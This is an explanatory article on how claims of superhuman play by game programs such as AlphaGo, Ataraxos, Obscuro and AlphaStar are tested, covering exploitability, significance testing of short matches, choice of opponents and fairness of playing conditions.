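# How claims of superhuman game play are tested

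## Stating what is claimed

To claim superhuman play is to claim that a computer program plays a game better than the best people do. Researchers have claimed this, or nearly that, since the 1990s, first for checkers and chess, and later for Go, several forms of poker, the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and the board game Stratego. Games suit the comparison because they have fixed rules and a clear result, and because many people have spent years getting good at them. The usual evidence is a match in which the program and one or more strong players play an agreed number of games. Sometimes the developers instead connect the program to a public game server, where it plays whichever opponents are available.

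"Superhuman" has no agreed meaning in research on game-playing programs. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a paper on testing AI systems in general, calls "super-human performance" a vague term. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts IBM's chess machine Deep Blue as superhuman because of its 1997 match with the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a program that played a series against the most decorated Stratego player in history. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses it for a combination of results, including first place on a public ranking and winning scores against the two strongest humans. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026)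 applies it to results above either human level or "strong practical baselines", so a program could qualify without playing a human.

At least four different claims sit behind the one word:

- The program beats typical experts.
- The program ranks above nearly all rated players.
- The program beats the best living player in a match.
- No opponent, human or machine, can beat the program by much.

Claims that a program beats experts, ranks high or beats the champion compare it with existing players. The claim that no opponent can win by much against it covers every possible way of playing, including ways no person has tried, and does not follow from any of those comparisons. The most useful working definition of "superhuman" is better than the best humans at a stated game, under stated conditions and by a stated measure.

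### What the players can see

Most of these games are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess and Go are games of perfect information, because both players see the whole position. In games of imperfect information, such as poker and Stratego, a player cannot see everything relevant, such as the opponent's cards or the identity of the opponent's pieces. The amount of hidden information varies widely. A player of two-player Texas hold'em can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands, while Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible piece configurations in Stratego above 10^33. Generals.io, an online war game on a grid, hides most of the map and has both players move simultaneously, so neither knows what the other is about to do.

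These are the main games and the systems that play them, with the year of the main test or paper.

| Game | Sides | What a player cannot see | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 | Nothing | Deep Blue (IBM, 1997); AlphaZero (DeepMind, 2017) |
| Go | 2 | Nothing | AlphaGo (DeepMind, 2016); AlphaZero; KataGo (open source, 2019) |
| Limit Texas hold'em (bets of fixed size) | 2 | Opponent's cards | Polaris (University of Alberta, 2008); Cepheus (University of Alberta, 2015) |
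| No-limit Texas hold'em | 2 | Opponent's cards | Claudico (Carnegie Mellon, 2015); DeepStack (Alberta and Prague, 2017); Libratus (Carnegie Mellon, 2017) |
| No-limit Texas hold'em | 6 | Opponents' cards | Pluribus (Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, 2019) |
| StarCraft II | 2 | Parts of the map | AlphaStar (DeepMind, 2019) |
| Dota 2 | 2 teams of 5 | Parts of the map | OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2019) |
| Stratego | 2 | Identity of opponent's pieces | DeepNash (DeepMind, 2022); Ataraxos (Carnegie Mellon, MIT and others, 2025) |
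| Diplomacy | 7 | Other players' orders and private talks | Cicero (Meta, 2022) |
| Generals.io | 2 | Most of the map | Average Joe (Prague, 2026) |

### Best responses and equilibria

In a game with hidden information, a predictable player loses points. If a poker player bets big only with good cards, opponents learn to fold to those bets. Good players therefore use a mixed strategy, in which they give each available action a probability and choose at random according to those probabilities.

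A player's average score can depend on the opponent, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Player A chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against Player B, who always plays scissors, A wins with rock in half of all games, loses with paper in a quarter and ties the rest, so A gains 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game on average. Against Player C, who always plays paper, A loses with rock in half the games and wins with scissors in a quarter, so A loses 0.25 per game on average. Against someone who always plays rock, A breaks even on average.

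The best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that earns the most against it. The best response to A is to play paper every time, as C does. Mixing in other moves cannot help, because a mixture earns an average of what rock, paper and scissors each earn, and paper earns the most.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that builders of game programs care so much about equilibria because, in a two-player zero-sum game, a player using one cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee requires that the rules favour neither side or that the players take turns in the better seat, and it does not hold with three or more players.

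Few programs for large games reach an exact equilibrium, so the practical question is how far off they are. Exploitability measures this. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it for a strategy σ as

ε(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ))

where v is the value of the game (what a player earns on average when both sides play an equilibrium), b(σ) is the best response to σ, and u(σ, b(σ)) is what σ earns against that best response. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and A earns −0.25 against paper, so A's exploitability is 0.25. B and C each lose every game to the right opponent, which gives them an exploitability of 1. The equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0. In poker, where one seat is better than the other, researchers average over the two seats.

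### Why beating people does not settle the worst case

In a rock-paper-scissors example, player A beats B, and B beats C because scissors cut paper. From these two results, one would expect A to beat C, but C beats A. Game theorists call such results non-transitive, and an Elo rating cannot represent them because it gives each player a single number. C beats A despite being four times as exploitable, so a head-to-head result and a worst-case measure can rank the same two players in opposite orders.

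Now suppose that every human expert in the world happens to play like B. Player A gains 0.25 per game from each of them, tops any ranking of the field and beats the reigning champion. Every claim that compares A with people comes out true, and A still loses to anyone who thinks of playing paper. Someone who always chose rock would do better still on the record, winning every single game, while being as exploitable as the game allows. The equilibrium player would tie with everybody and impress nobody. (Real games are kinder to equilibrium play. As Brown and Sandholm point out, opponents in complicated games make mistakes, and then an equilibrium strategy wins on average without having to look for them.)

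One could object that rock-paper-scissors involves no skill, and that in a deep game the better player simply beats the worse one. This objection has some merit. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes chess, shogi and Go as mostly transitive, unlike StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, where observers have found cycles. Some theorists have gone further and argued that games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger. If so, a program far above human level would be fairly sure to beat any opponent.

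In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy, a strategy meant only to beat one particular program, against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo beats professionals, the adversarial policy beats KataGo, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversarial policy. Even in a game people have studied for thousands of years, then, a player that beats a stronger opponent may still lose to a weaker one.

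Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability (the average loss to a best response) of several entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean, a rival it had narrowly beaten. The competition ranked programs by their results against each other, and no entrant was playing a best response to Rockhopper.

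In perfect-information games too, strong play can fall short of perfect play. Connect Four is small enough for a solver to find the best moves in any position. Kong and colleagues trained Connect Four programs through self-play, using AlphaZero's method, and checked 60 complete games against the solver. They reported that the programs played well, but the programs chose one of the solver's best moves on 1,700 of 2,165 turns, about 79%, and every game contained at least one mistake. No such solver exists for full games of chess or Go, so nobody can run the same check on the famous programs that play them.

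### The kinds of evidence

Developers can offer four kinds of evidence. A match against named experts can show that the program beat those people at that time and under those conditions, and readers can look up how good the experts were. Games against anonymous players on a public server can show where the program stands in a large population with many styles of play, though the developers rarely know who was playing or how hard they were trying. Matches against other programs can run to millions of games, which can reveal tiny differences in strength between them. Mathematical bounds can show that no opponent could win more than a certain amount, or that some opponent could win at least a certain amount.

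Each kind of evidence can be overstated in its own way. Matches between programs support a claim about humans only indirectly, when the new program beats an older one that once beat professionals. Player A shows that this is weak evidence on its own. A low bound on exploitability limits how much any opponent, including a human, can win from the program on average, but it does not show that the program would beat humans. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy cannot be exploited, but it only breaks even on average against any opponent.

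Researchers cannot calculate exploitability exactly in most large games. According to *Approximate exploitability* (2020), they use substitutes, such as whether people can beat the program. That paper counts DeepStack and Libratus as strong partly because they beat professionals. A claim about all possible opponents may therefore rest on results against a few dozen real ones. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) warn against this substitution. In their example, an equilibrium player of rock-paper-scissors ties with someone who almost always plays rock, and the result doesn't show how different the two strategies are.

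### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

All evidence from playing games yields an average, which depends partly on luck. Luck is a bigger problem in games where good play is deliberately random. Sokota and colleagues note that competent players beat the very best more often in Stratego than in chess.

Suppose a program wins 16 of 25 games, or 64%, with no draws. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, given the number of games. For a win rate p over n games, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 9.6 percentage points. If the program had won 64 of 100 games, the win rate would be the same but the standard error would be 4.8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games, so close contests take many games to settle.

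The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average, as *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains for medical data. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the 25-game match, the interval runs from 45% to 83%, so the program could be the weaker player. For 100 games, it runs from 55% to 73%.

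The p-value is the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if a null hypothesis were true. In this setting, the null hypothesis is usually that the two sides are equally strong. If they were, the program would win 16 or more of 25 games about 11% of the time (p = 0.11), and 64 or more of 100 about 0.3% of the time (p = 0.003). By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

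*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that people often misread p-values, including people with advanced statistical training. One mistake is to read a p-value of 0.003 as a 0.3% chance that the players are equal. Another is to assume that a small p-value means a large advantage. Winning 51% of 100,000 games gives a far smaller p-value than winning 64 of 100, but most players would call a program that won 51% of its games barely better than its opponent.

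The calculation also assumes that the games are independent and have the same odds, which isn't true when a person is learning how the program plays. Sokota and colleagues give a p-value for their Stratego series but say the games were far from independent, because their opponent could adapt between games and the program could not. Straka and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the ten weekly rankings their program topped, and treat them as one continuous record instead of ten separate tests.

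## Choosing expert opponents and reading a short match

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played five official games against Fan Hui, five against Lee Sedol and three against Ke Jie. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, and Obscuro, a program for a chess variant with hidden pieces, each played twenty games against its most famous opponent. The results of such short series depend a lot on luck, the choice of opponent, what that person stood to gain, and how much he could find out about the program.

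### Who counts as the best

Fan Hui was the first professional to lose to a program in a full game of Go without a handicap. He had won the European championship three years running and held the professional rank of 2 dan, on a scale that goes up to 9. After AlphaGo beat him 5–0, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) said that it played "at the level of the strongest human players", but a match against one opponent well below the top cannot support that claim.

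Lee Sedol was a much better choice of opponent. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called him the top player of the past decade, though someone else may have been stronger at the time of the match. For the next match, DeepMind went by the rankings and chose Ke Jie, whom Hassabis and Fan (2017) introduced as the world's number one in *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players*.

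Pim Niemeijer, who played Ataraxos, is a top Stratego player by both ranking and titles. He has won four world championships, a joint record, and has spent over 600 weeks ranked first. He had also beaten DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, in a demonstration game.

Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, invited the top player on chess.com's Fog of War leaderboard in August 2024, who was rated 2318, to play Obscuro. That leaderboard listed about 19,000 active players the following spring. Go has a far larger following and a long professional tradition, so its champion has faced much harder competition. The best player of a young online game may be some way below the level people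 could reach if thousands of them played it for a living.

Researchers can also test a system against a panel of experts instead of a single champion. Sokota and colleagues did this for Barrage Stratego, a variant with 8 pieces a side instead of 40, recruiting three of the four top-ranked players. A panel takes more organising, and a fixed number of games leaves fewer for each member, but the result depends less on one player's style or temporary poor form.

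### Pay, rest and study

A match provides little evidence if the human isn't trying, so developers often pay their opponents to play well. DeepMind offered $1 million to the winner of the Lee match and promised the money to charities and Go organisations if AlphaGo won. Niemeijer was offered $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and he earned $1,300 out of a possible $3,000.

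An advantage of the cheaper scheme is that Niemeijer could win money in every game, whereas Lee could no longer win the million after losing the first three. But paying by the game discourages experiments. A player who tries a strange opening to see how the program responds, and loses, is $100 worse off than if he had won, even if he learns something useful for next week.

Rest matters because only the human player gets tired. Fan Hui played two games a day for five days, a slow one in the morning and a fast one in the afternoon, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*. Lee's five games took a week, with two days off. Obscuro's opponent played ten fast games on each of two days. Niemeijer had three weeks to play his twenty games.

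Expert opponents may also study a program's earlier games. Silver and colleagues published the moves of AlphaGo's official games with Fan Hui six weeks before the Lee match, so Lee had five games to study, all played by an earlier version of the program. Ke Jie also had Lee's games and a series that AlphaGo had played online under a pseudonym. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, report that Ke opened his first game with a corner move that AlphaGo favoured and people rarely played. He still lost, and he told reporters that AlphaGo had become a "completely different player" since the Lee match (*Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*, The Christian Science Monitor).

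A human can prepare properly only against a frozen system, one that does not change during the test. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could count on any weakness he found in one game still being there in the next. Obscuro's opponent had one night between sessions to review the first ten games.

### The results

AlphaGo played five slow games and five fast games against Fan Hui in October 2015. Fan Hui chose the time limits and playing conditions, and the two sides agreed beforehand that only the slow games would decide the match. AlphaGo won those 5–0, one by 2.5 points and the rest by resignation, but won the fast games only 3–2.

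In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. It won the first three games, which decided the match, but the organisers had arranged for all five to be played. Lee won the fourth, helped by a move that commentators called brilliant and by AlphaGo's mistake in reply. If play had stopped once the match was decided, the score would have been 3–0.

Ke Jie lost all three of his games to AlphaGo in May 2017, the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. That margin is a poor measure of how close the game was if the program was trained like the original AlphaGo, which Silver and colleagues trained on wins and losses, with no extra credit for a larger margin. At the same event AlphaGo beat a team of five professionals playing together, and DeepMind then retired it, according to 9to5Google's *AlphaGo retires after decisive sweep as DeepMind moves on to practical applications*.

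The three matches add up to an impressive twelve wins in thirteen games, but the total doesn't measure the strength of any one program, because three different versions of AlphaGo played them and the versions were far apart in strength. DeepMind (2017) later reported that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had beaten the champion-defeating version by 100 games to 0.

Sokota and colleagues, who developed Ataraxos, announced their result in a November 2025 preprint, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, lost 1 and drew 4, which is an "effective win rate" of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. A former runner-up at the world championship told them that margins between top players are normally very small. Before publishing, they also let anyone attending the 2025 Stratego World Championship play the program,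 and it won 38 of 40 games.

Obscuro first played 117 games against people with chess.com ratings from 1450 to 2006. Zhang and Sandholm threw out 17 of them, for reasons including disconnections, opponents who left early and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100. Throwing out games after the fact can hide bad results, but there is a simple check: count every excluded game as a loss. Obscuro would still have won 97 of 117, or 83%. (The three real losses are not proof of bad play, either. As the paper points out, even a perfect player of this game would occasionally lose to someone moving at random.)

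None of those opponents was rated within 300 points of the top-ranked player, so the claim of superhuman play depends on the second test, in which Obscuro beat that player 16–4.

### The exact binomial test

If two players are equally strong and there are no draws, each game is like a coin toss, and a five-game match can go 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways. In one of them the program wins every game, and in five it loses exactly one. A program no stronger than its opponent would therefore win at least four games with probability 6/32, or about 19%, which is the p-value for AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee.

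For k wins in n games, the same counting gives

p = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i of the n games the program wins. This is the exact binomial test. The word "exact" means that it counts the possible outcomes directly and does not approximate them with a bell curve.

A 3–0 score gives p = 1/8, so a three-game match can never reach the customary 5% threshold. In a five-game match, only a 5–0 score does, with p = 1/32, or about 3%. Even a program that wins 80% of its games against the champion would win all five only about a third of the time.

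The Fan Hui match shows why it helps to decide in advance which games count. The five slow games alone give p = 0.031, while all ten games, with a score of 8–2, give p = 0.055. A researcher who could pick between these after the match could therefore decide whether the result was statistically significant.

These p-values are one-sided, meaning they count only outcomes in which the program does at least this well. A two-sided p-value also counts outcomes that are just as lopsided in the human's favour, so it is twice as large when the null hypothesis is equal strength. For 16 wins in 20, the one-sided p-value is 6,196/1,048,576, or 0.0059. Zhang and Sandholm report the two-sided value, 0.0118. Sokota and colleagues give a one-sided figure, "less than 2.6 × 10⁻⁴", which has to be doubled before the two papers can be compared.

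The p-value also depends on how draws are treated. The Ataraxos analysis tests whether the program was more likely to win than to lose, so it excludes the four draws. That leaves 15 wins in 16 games, and p = 17/65,536, or just under 0.00026. A harder test is whether Ataraxos wins more than half of all its games against Niemeijer, with draws counted as failures. The score is then 15 out of 20 and p = 0.021, about 80 times as large. Both calculations are legitimate, but they answer different questions.

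### How large the advantage might be

An estimate of the size of the advantage needs a confidence interval, but the usual one, two standard errors either side of the average, is unreliable for short matches. After a 5–0 win, the measured win rate is 100% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the program is certain to win every game.

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by running the binomial test at win rates other than 50%. The lower end is the win rate at which the program would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the win rate at which it would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. For a 5–0 score, the lower end q solves q⁵ = 0.025, which gives 48%, and the upper end is 100%. Other scores require a computer. The method is conservative, so its intervals tend to be slightly too wide.

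The table applies both methods to the matches with leading players, leaving out draws.

| Match | Wins–losses | One-sided p | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo v Fan Hui (slow games) | 5–0 | 0.031 | 48% to 100% |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 0.19 | 28% to 99.5% |
| AlphaGo v Ke Jie | 3–0 | 0.125 | 29% to 100% |
| Obscuro v top-ranked player | 16–4 | 0.006 | 56% to 94% |
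| Ataraxos v Niemeijer | 15–1 | 0.0003 | 70% to 99.8% |

The score of the Lee match is consistent with a wide range of strengths, from a program that would lose most of its games against him to one that would hardly ever lose. Nobody seriously doubts today that Go programs are stronger than Lee was, but the evidence for this came after the match.

Obscuro's interval stays above 50%, so the match supports the claim that it was the stronger player, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Zhang and Sandholm convert the 80% score into a lead of 241 points on the Elo scale, on which the gap between two ratings predicts the expected score. The same conversion puts the ends of the interval at about 44 points, a slight lead, and 486 points, a very large one.

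Longer series give more precise estimates of the win rate. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* gives a record of 199–70 against the game's top two humans. This 74% win rate is lower than Obscuro's, but its interval is narrower, from 68% to 79%.

### How many games a match needs

Suppose a program's true win rate against the champion is 55%, and its developers want an 80% chance (the test's power) of getting a one-sided p-value below 0.05. Two conditions determine the number of games needed, n.

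First, the win rate over n games must exceed 0.50 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Between equal players, the win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n and is more than 1.645 standard errors above 50% only 5% of the time.

Second, the program has to clear that threshold 80% of the time. Its measured win rate centres on 55%, with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45)/√n = 0.497/√n, and it lands above 0.55 − 0.842 × 0.497/√n in 80% of matches. Setting the two expressions equal gives

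0.05 × √n = 1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.497 = 1.241

so √n is 24.8 and n is about 620. At Niemeijer's pace of twenty games in three weeks, that would take almost two years.

Larger advantages take far fewer games to detect, about 150 for a true win rate of 60% and 37 for 70%. A twenty-game match suits a program that wins at least three-quarters of its games, but it is nearly useless for one that is only slightly better than its opponent. To get p below 0.05 in twenty games, a program must win at least 15. A program with a true win rate of 55% would do that only about 6% of the time, compared with 2% for a program equal to its opponent. A short match that ends without a significant result is therefore poor evidence that the human is as good as the program.

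The Barrage Stratego evaluation came close to this situation. Sokota and colleagues started it before part of their program was ready, so the first three series used a version that chose its moves without searching ahead. Each of the four series lasted 50 games. The p-value for each series comes from a binomial test that excludes draws.

| Opponent (world rank) | Version | Wins–losses–draws | Effective win rate | One-sided p |
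|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | No search | 29–17–4 | 62% | 0.05 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | No search | 36–12–2 | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No search | 26–21–3 | 55% | 0.28 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | With search | 31–14–5 | 67% | 0.008 |

Fifty games against Niemeijer were too few to show a difference in strength between him and the version without search. Showing one would have taken hundreds more. Sokota and colleagues write that the version with search "substantially outperformed" the version without it in the second series. The improvement was 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so these two series alone do not establish that search helped. The second series does establish (p = 0.008) that the finished program was better than the top-ranked player.

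### Whether the games are independent

Every calculation so far treats the games as independent, with the same odds each time, but people learn, get tired, get discouraged and change their plans between days. Sokota and colleagues concede that their games were not independent, but argue that Niemeijer's freedom to adapt worked against Ataraxos. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, told them that this freedom was a large handicap for the program.

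The reply is a good one as far as learning goes. If the two sides start out equal and the human improves during the series, the program should win fewer than half the games, so a 15–1 score would be even more surprising than the binomial test implies.

There is some evidence that strong players use early games to learn. A professional commentator on the Lee match thought that Lee had played unlike himself in the first two games to look for a weakness, and after the fourth game another said that Lee could now "read AlphaGo better". But in a five-game match, a human who loses two exploratory games has to win all three of the others. The handicap that de Boer described matters only when the series is long enough for the human to explore in some games and use what they learn in later ones.

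Tiredness and discouragement have the opposite effect, and the reply does not address them. Three weeks is a sensible precaution against fatigue, but ten games a day does little to prevent it, even when the games are fast.

The results of games played on the same day may also be correlated. Suppose Obscuro and its human opponent were equally strong on average, but the human had good and bad days, so that Obscuro's chance of winning typically differed from 50% by 16 percentage points. The correlation between two games on the same day would then be 0.1. With ten games on each of two days, this would raise the two-sided p-value for a 16–4 score from 0.012 to about 0.07. Nobody knows the real correlation, but even one this small would make the result no longer significant at the 5% level.

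Ataraxos's result has a larger margin than Obscuro's. If good and bad days nearly doubled the variance of its results, as they do in the Obscuro example, its one-sided p-value would still be around 0.01. Developers can also help readers judge a result by publishing the games in order, as both teams did. If the human scores better in the second half of a series, he was probably learning. The overall score then understates the program's initial advantage and may overstate how well it would do in the next twenty games.

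### From one champion to everyone else

More games against Niemeijer would give a more precise estimate of how Ataraxos does against Niemeijer, but they would not show how it does against other people, because the sample would still include only one opponent.

A win over the champion is usually taken to imply that a program would beat everyone else, since the champion beats them. This inference works to the extent that the game is transitive. The Barrage results show how much can depend on the opponent. The version without search scored 74% against the third-ranked player, 62% against the fourth and 55% against the first. The result against the third-ranked player would have been convincing on its own, but the result against the first was not significant. Sokota and colleagues give a combined p-value below 0.000013 for the four series, which is evidence that their programs beat this group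 of players on average, a weaker claim than beating each of them.

The games at the Stratego World Championship fill part of the gap because they involved a range of players and styles. Ataraxos won 38 of 40, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 83% to 99.4% for its win rate. But these were casual demonstration games, and the visitors had little chance to study the program first. Niemeijer's series tested it in more depth but against only one player, so the two together make a better case than either would alone. Ataraxos has yet to face a strong player who spends months looking for a flaw in it.

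Champions may not be the right people to find a program's weaknesses. They win titles by beating other people, and a program's weaknesses can lie in positions that no sensible person would play for. An adversarial policy beat KataGo by exploiting such a weakness. A match with the world champion would not have revealed it unless the champion had been willing to play very badly in the specific way that exploits it.

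## Making the conditions of play comparable

A program can beat a person without making better decisions if the conditions of play favour it. It may react faster than a person can move, or see the whole playing field while its opponent sees only a small part. It may have more time or far more hardware for choosing its moves. Its developers may have restricted the rules to the part of the game it plays well, or withheld its earlier games from an opponent whose own games are public.

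Physical differences between people and programs hardly matter in board games. A human assistant placed AlphaGo's stones, and using a robot arm instead would not have made the match fairer. These differences matter more in video games, where people act continuously through a screen, mouse and keyboard, and designers balance the game around how quickly people can act.

### Seven dimensions of fairness

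Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, divide the possible inequalities into seven dimensions:

- **Input:** whether both sides receive the same information in the same form.
- **Output:** whether they have the same actions, reaction speed and precision.
- **Experience:** how much each side has played.
- **Knowledge:** what each side has from others, such as opening books.
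- **Compute:** how much processing power each side has, which is hard to define for a brain.
- **Psychological:** whether both can suffer from fear or fatigue.
- **Common sense:** what each side knows about the world outside the game. This one usually favours people.

When two people play each other, fairness normally concerns only input and output. People praise a player who calculates further ahead or stays calmer, but they may see the same advantages in a machine as unfair.

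Trying to equalise every condition of play leads to absurd results. Deep Blue could look up openings and endgames in stored tables, so perhaps Kasparov should have had tables too, and a spare board for trying out moves. If the human keeps getting more aids, he eventually has a copy of the program, and the program is playing against itself. Taking aids away from the program works no better, because everything it does is some kind of calculation. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only something very like a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely fair terms, and that success in a single game cannot show human-level intelligence.

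That conclusion is less of a problem for a claim about one game under stated conditions. Developers can say which inequalities they left in, and readers can judge whether those could have decided the result, although this turned out to be difficult in StarCraft II.

### The matches against TLO and MaNa

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's buildings. Both players act at the same time, and a typical game lasts about ten minutes. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. Professionals usually specialise in one race.

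In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0, first Dario Wünsch (TLO) and a week later Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019.

All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. TLO normally plays Zerg, so Protoss was his second-best race, although he still played it in Grandmaster, the game's top league. MaNa specializes in Protoss, and *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post announcing the matches, ranks him among the ten strongest Protoss players. His match is therefore the better evidence, though its 5–0 score, like the one against Fan Hui, is only just statistically significant.

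DeepMind had trained a large pool of agents against each other, and MaNa played a different one in each of his five games. One can defend this by treating the pool as a single player with a mixed strategy. But it made the program harder to study than a frozen system like Ataraxos, because a weakness that MaNa found in one game would help him in the next only if the next agent shared it.

The agents also saw the game differently. A person sees one screenful of the map at a time, plus a small overview, and has to spend time and actions moving the camera. AlphaStar received a list of every visible unit on the map, with its properties, directly from the game, so it didn't have to move a camera. It still couldn't see through the "fog of war", which hides areas that none of a player's units can see.

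After the December matches, DeepMind trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. MaNa played it live on the day of the announcement and won by repeatedly raiding its base while it mishandled its army.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) gives three possible explanations for AlphaStar's loss to MaNa in their sixth game. Having to control the camera may have made the game harder for the program. The new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. Or all the agents may have had weaknesses like the one MaNa exploited, and he needed six games to find one. One game is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but Korzekwa thought the first two more likely, and noted that agents with about a week's training had lost 94% of their practice games to the ones that later beat MaNa.

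On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, an agent that used a camera view did almost as well as one that could see the whole map. DeepMind cited this result and AlphaStar's average speed to argue that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map.

### Actions per minute

Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM, slower than MaNa at 390 and TLO at 678. DeepMind also said that AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to respond to what it saw.

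Average actions per minute (APM) over a whole game is a poor basis for comparison because people make many actions that achieve nothing, such as repeating a command or flicking between groups of units. TLO's figure was especially inflated because he used rapid-fire keys, as DeepMind acknowledged in a clarification five days later. When Korzekwa added pointless clicks to his own play, his APM rose from 50 to 130, but he did about as well as before.

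The other reason is that a short burst of actions at the right moment can win a battle, and with it the game. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar at 600 APM over any five seconds, with lower caps over longer periods. That allows 50 actions in five seconds, and a program could make most of them in one second without exceeding the five-second cap. In its clarification, DeepMind also said that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

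Korzekwa used the published replays to find out what each side was doing at its fastest. In the second game, MaNa's peak over five seconds was 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar's was 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, while switching between his workers and his main building, and AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, while directing individual units.

He then compared AlphaStar's combat peaks with those in 15 other replays of professional games. The professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and one won a game with a peak of 215. He could not confidently identify anyone who exceeded 400 to 450 once he discounted wasted clicks and orders to build things. AlphaStar's combat peak was near or above 500 in every game it won against MaNa, and on six occasions it averaged more than 500 for over five seconds.

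AlphaStar was also more accurate than human players, who lose accuracy as they speed up. It gave orders by specifying units and coordinates, so it could not misclick.

These measurements have weaknesses because Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat, was not an expert player, and used software that sometimes placed events a few seconds from where they happened. He reasonably concluded from them that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have influenced the match substantially. He thought it probably decided the match, but that this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. MaNa attributed the losses to AlphaStar's control of its units, since crucial decisions had determined the outcome of few of the games.

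In an online analysis quoted by Boing Boing, Aleksi Pietikäinen suggested that AlphaStar had picked up the human habit of useless clicking because it began by imitating recordings of human games. He suspected that DeepMind could not train this habit out and had to loosen the speed limit to make room for it, which let the program use the extra actions in battles. He was guessing at DeepMind's reasons and had no inside information.

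### The revised limits

DeepMind changed the conditions before its next test. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) say that real-time matches between people and computers have no accepted definition of fairness. So they consulted professional players and employees of Blizzard, the game's publisher.

The new agents had to use a camera and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, down from 50. Each camera move counted as one of the 22. The agents took about 110 milliseconds to act on what they saw. They also decided in advance when to look next, waiting 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds, so they could be late to notice a surprise attack.

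The cap of 22 actions per five seconds is less strict than it sounds, because a single action could select some units, give them an order and choose a target. The game's own counter scores that as up to three actions, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October post accompanying the paper. At that rate the cap would allow 66 counted actions in five seconds, or 792 APM, far above the combat speeds that Korzekwa measured for people. The agents seem to have been slower than this in battle. Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 APM, all outside combat, in replays from people who believed they had met AlphaStar online.

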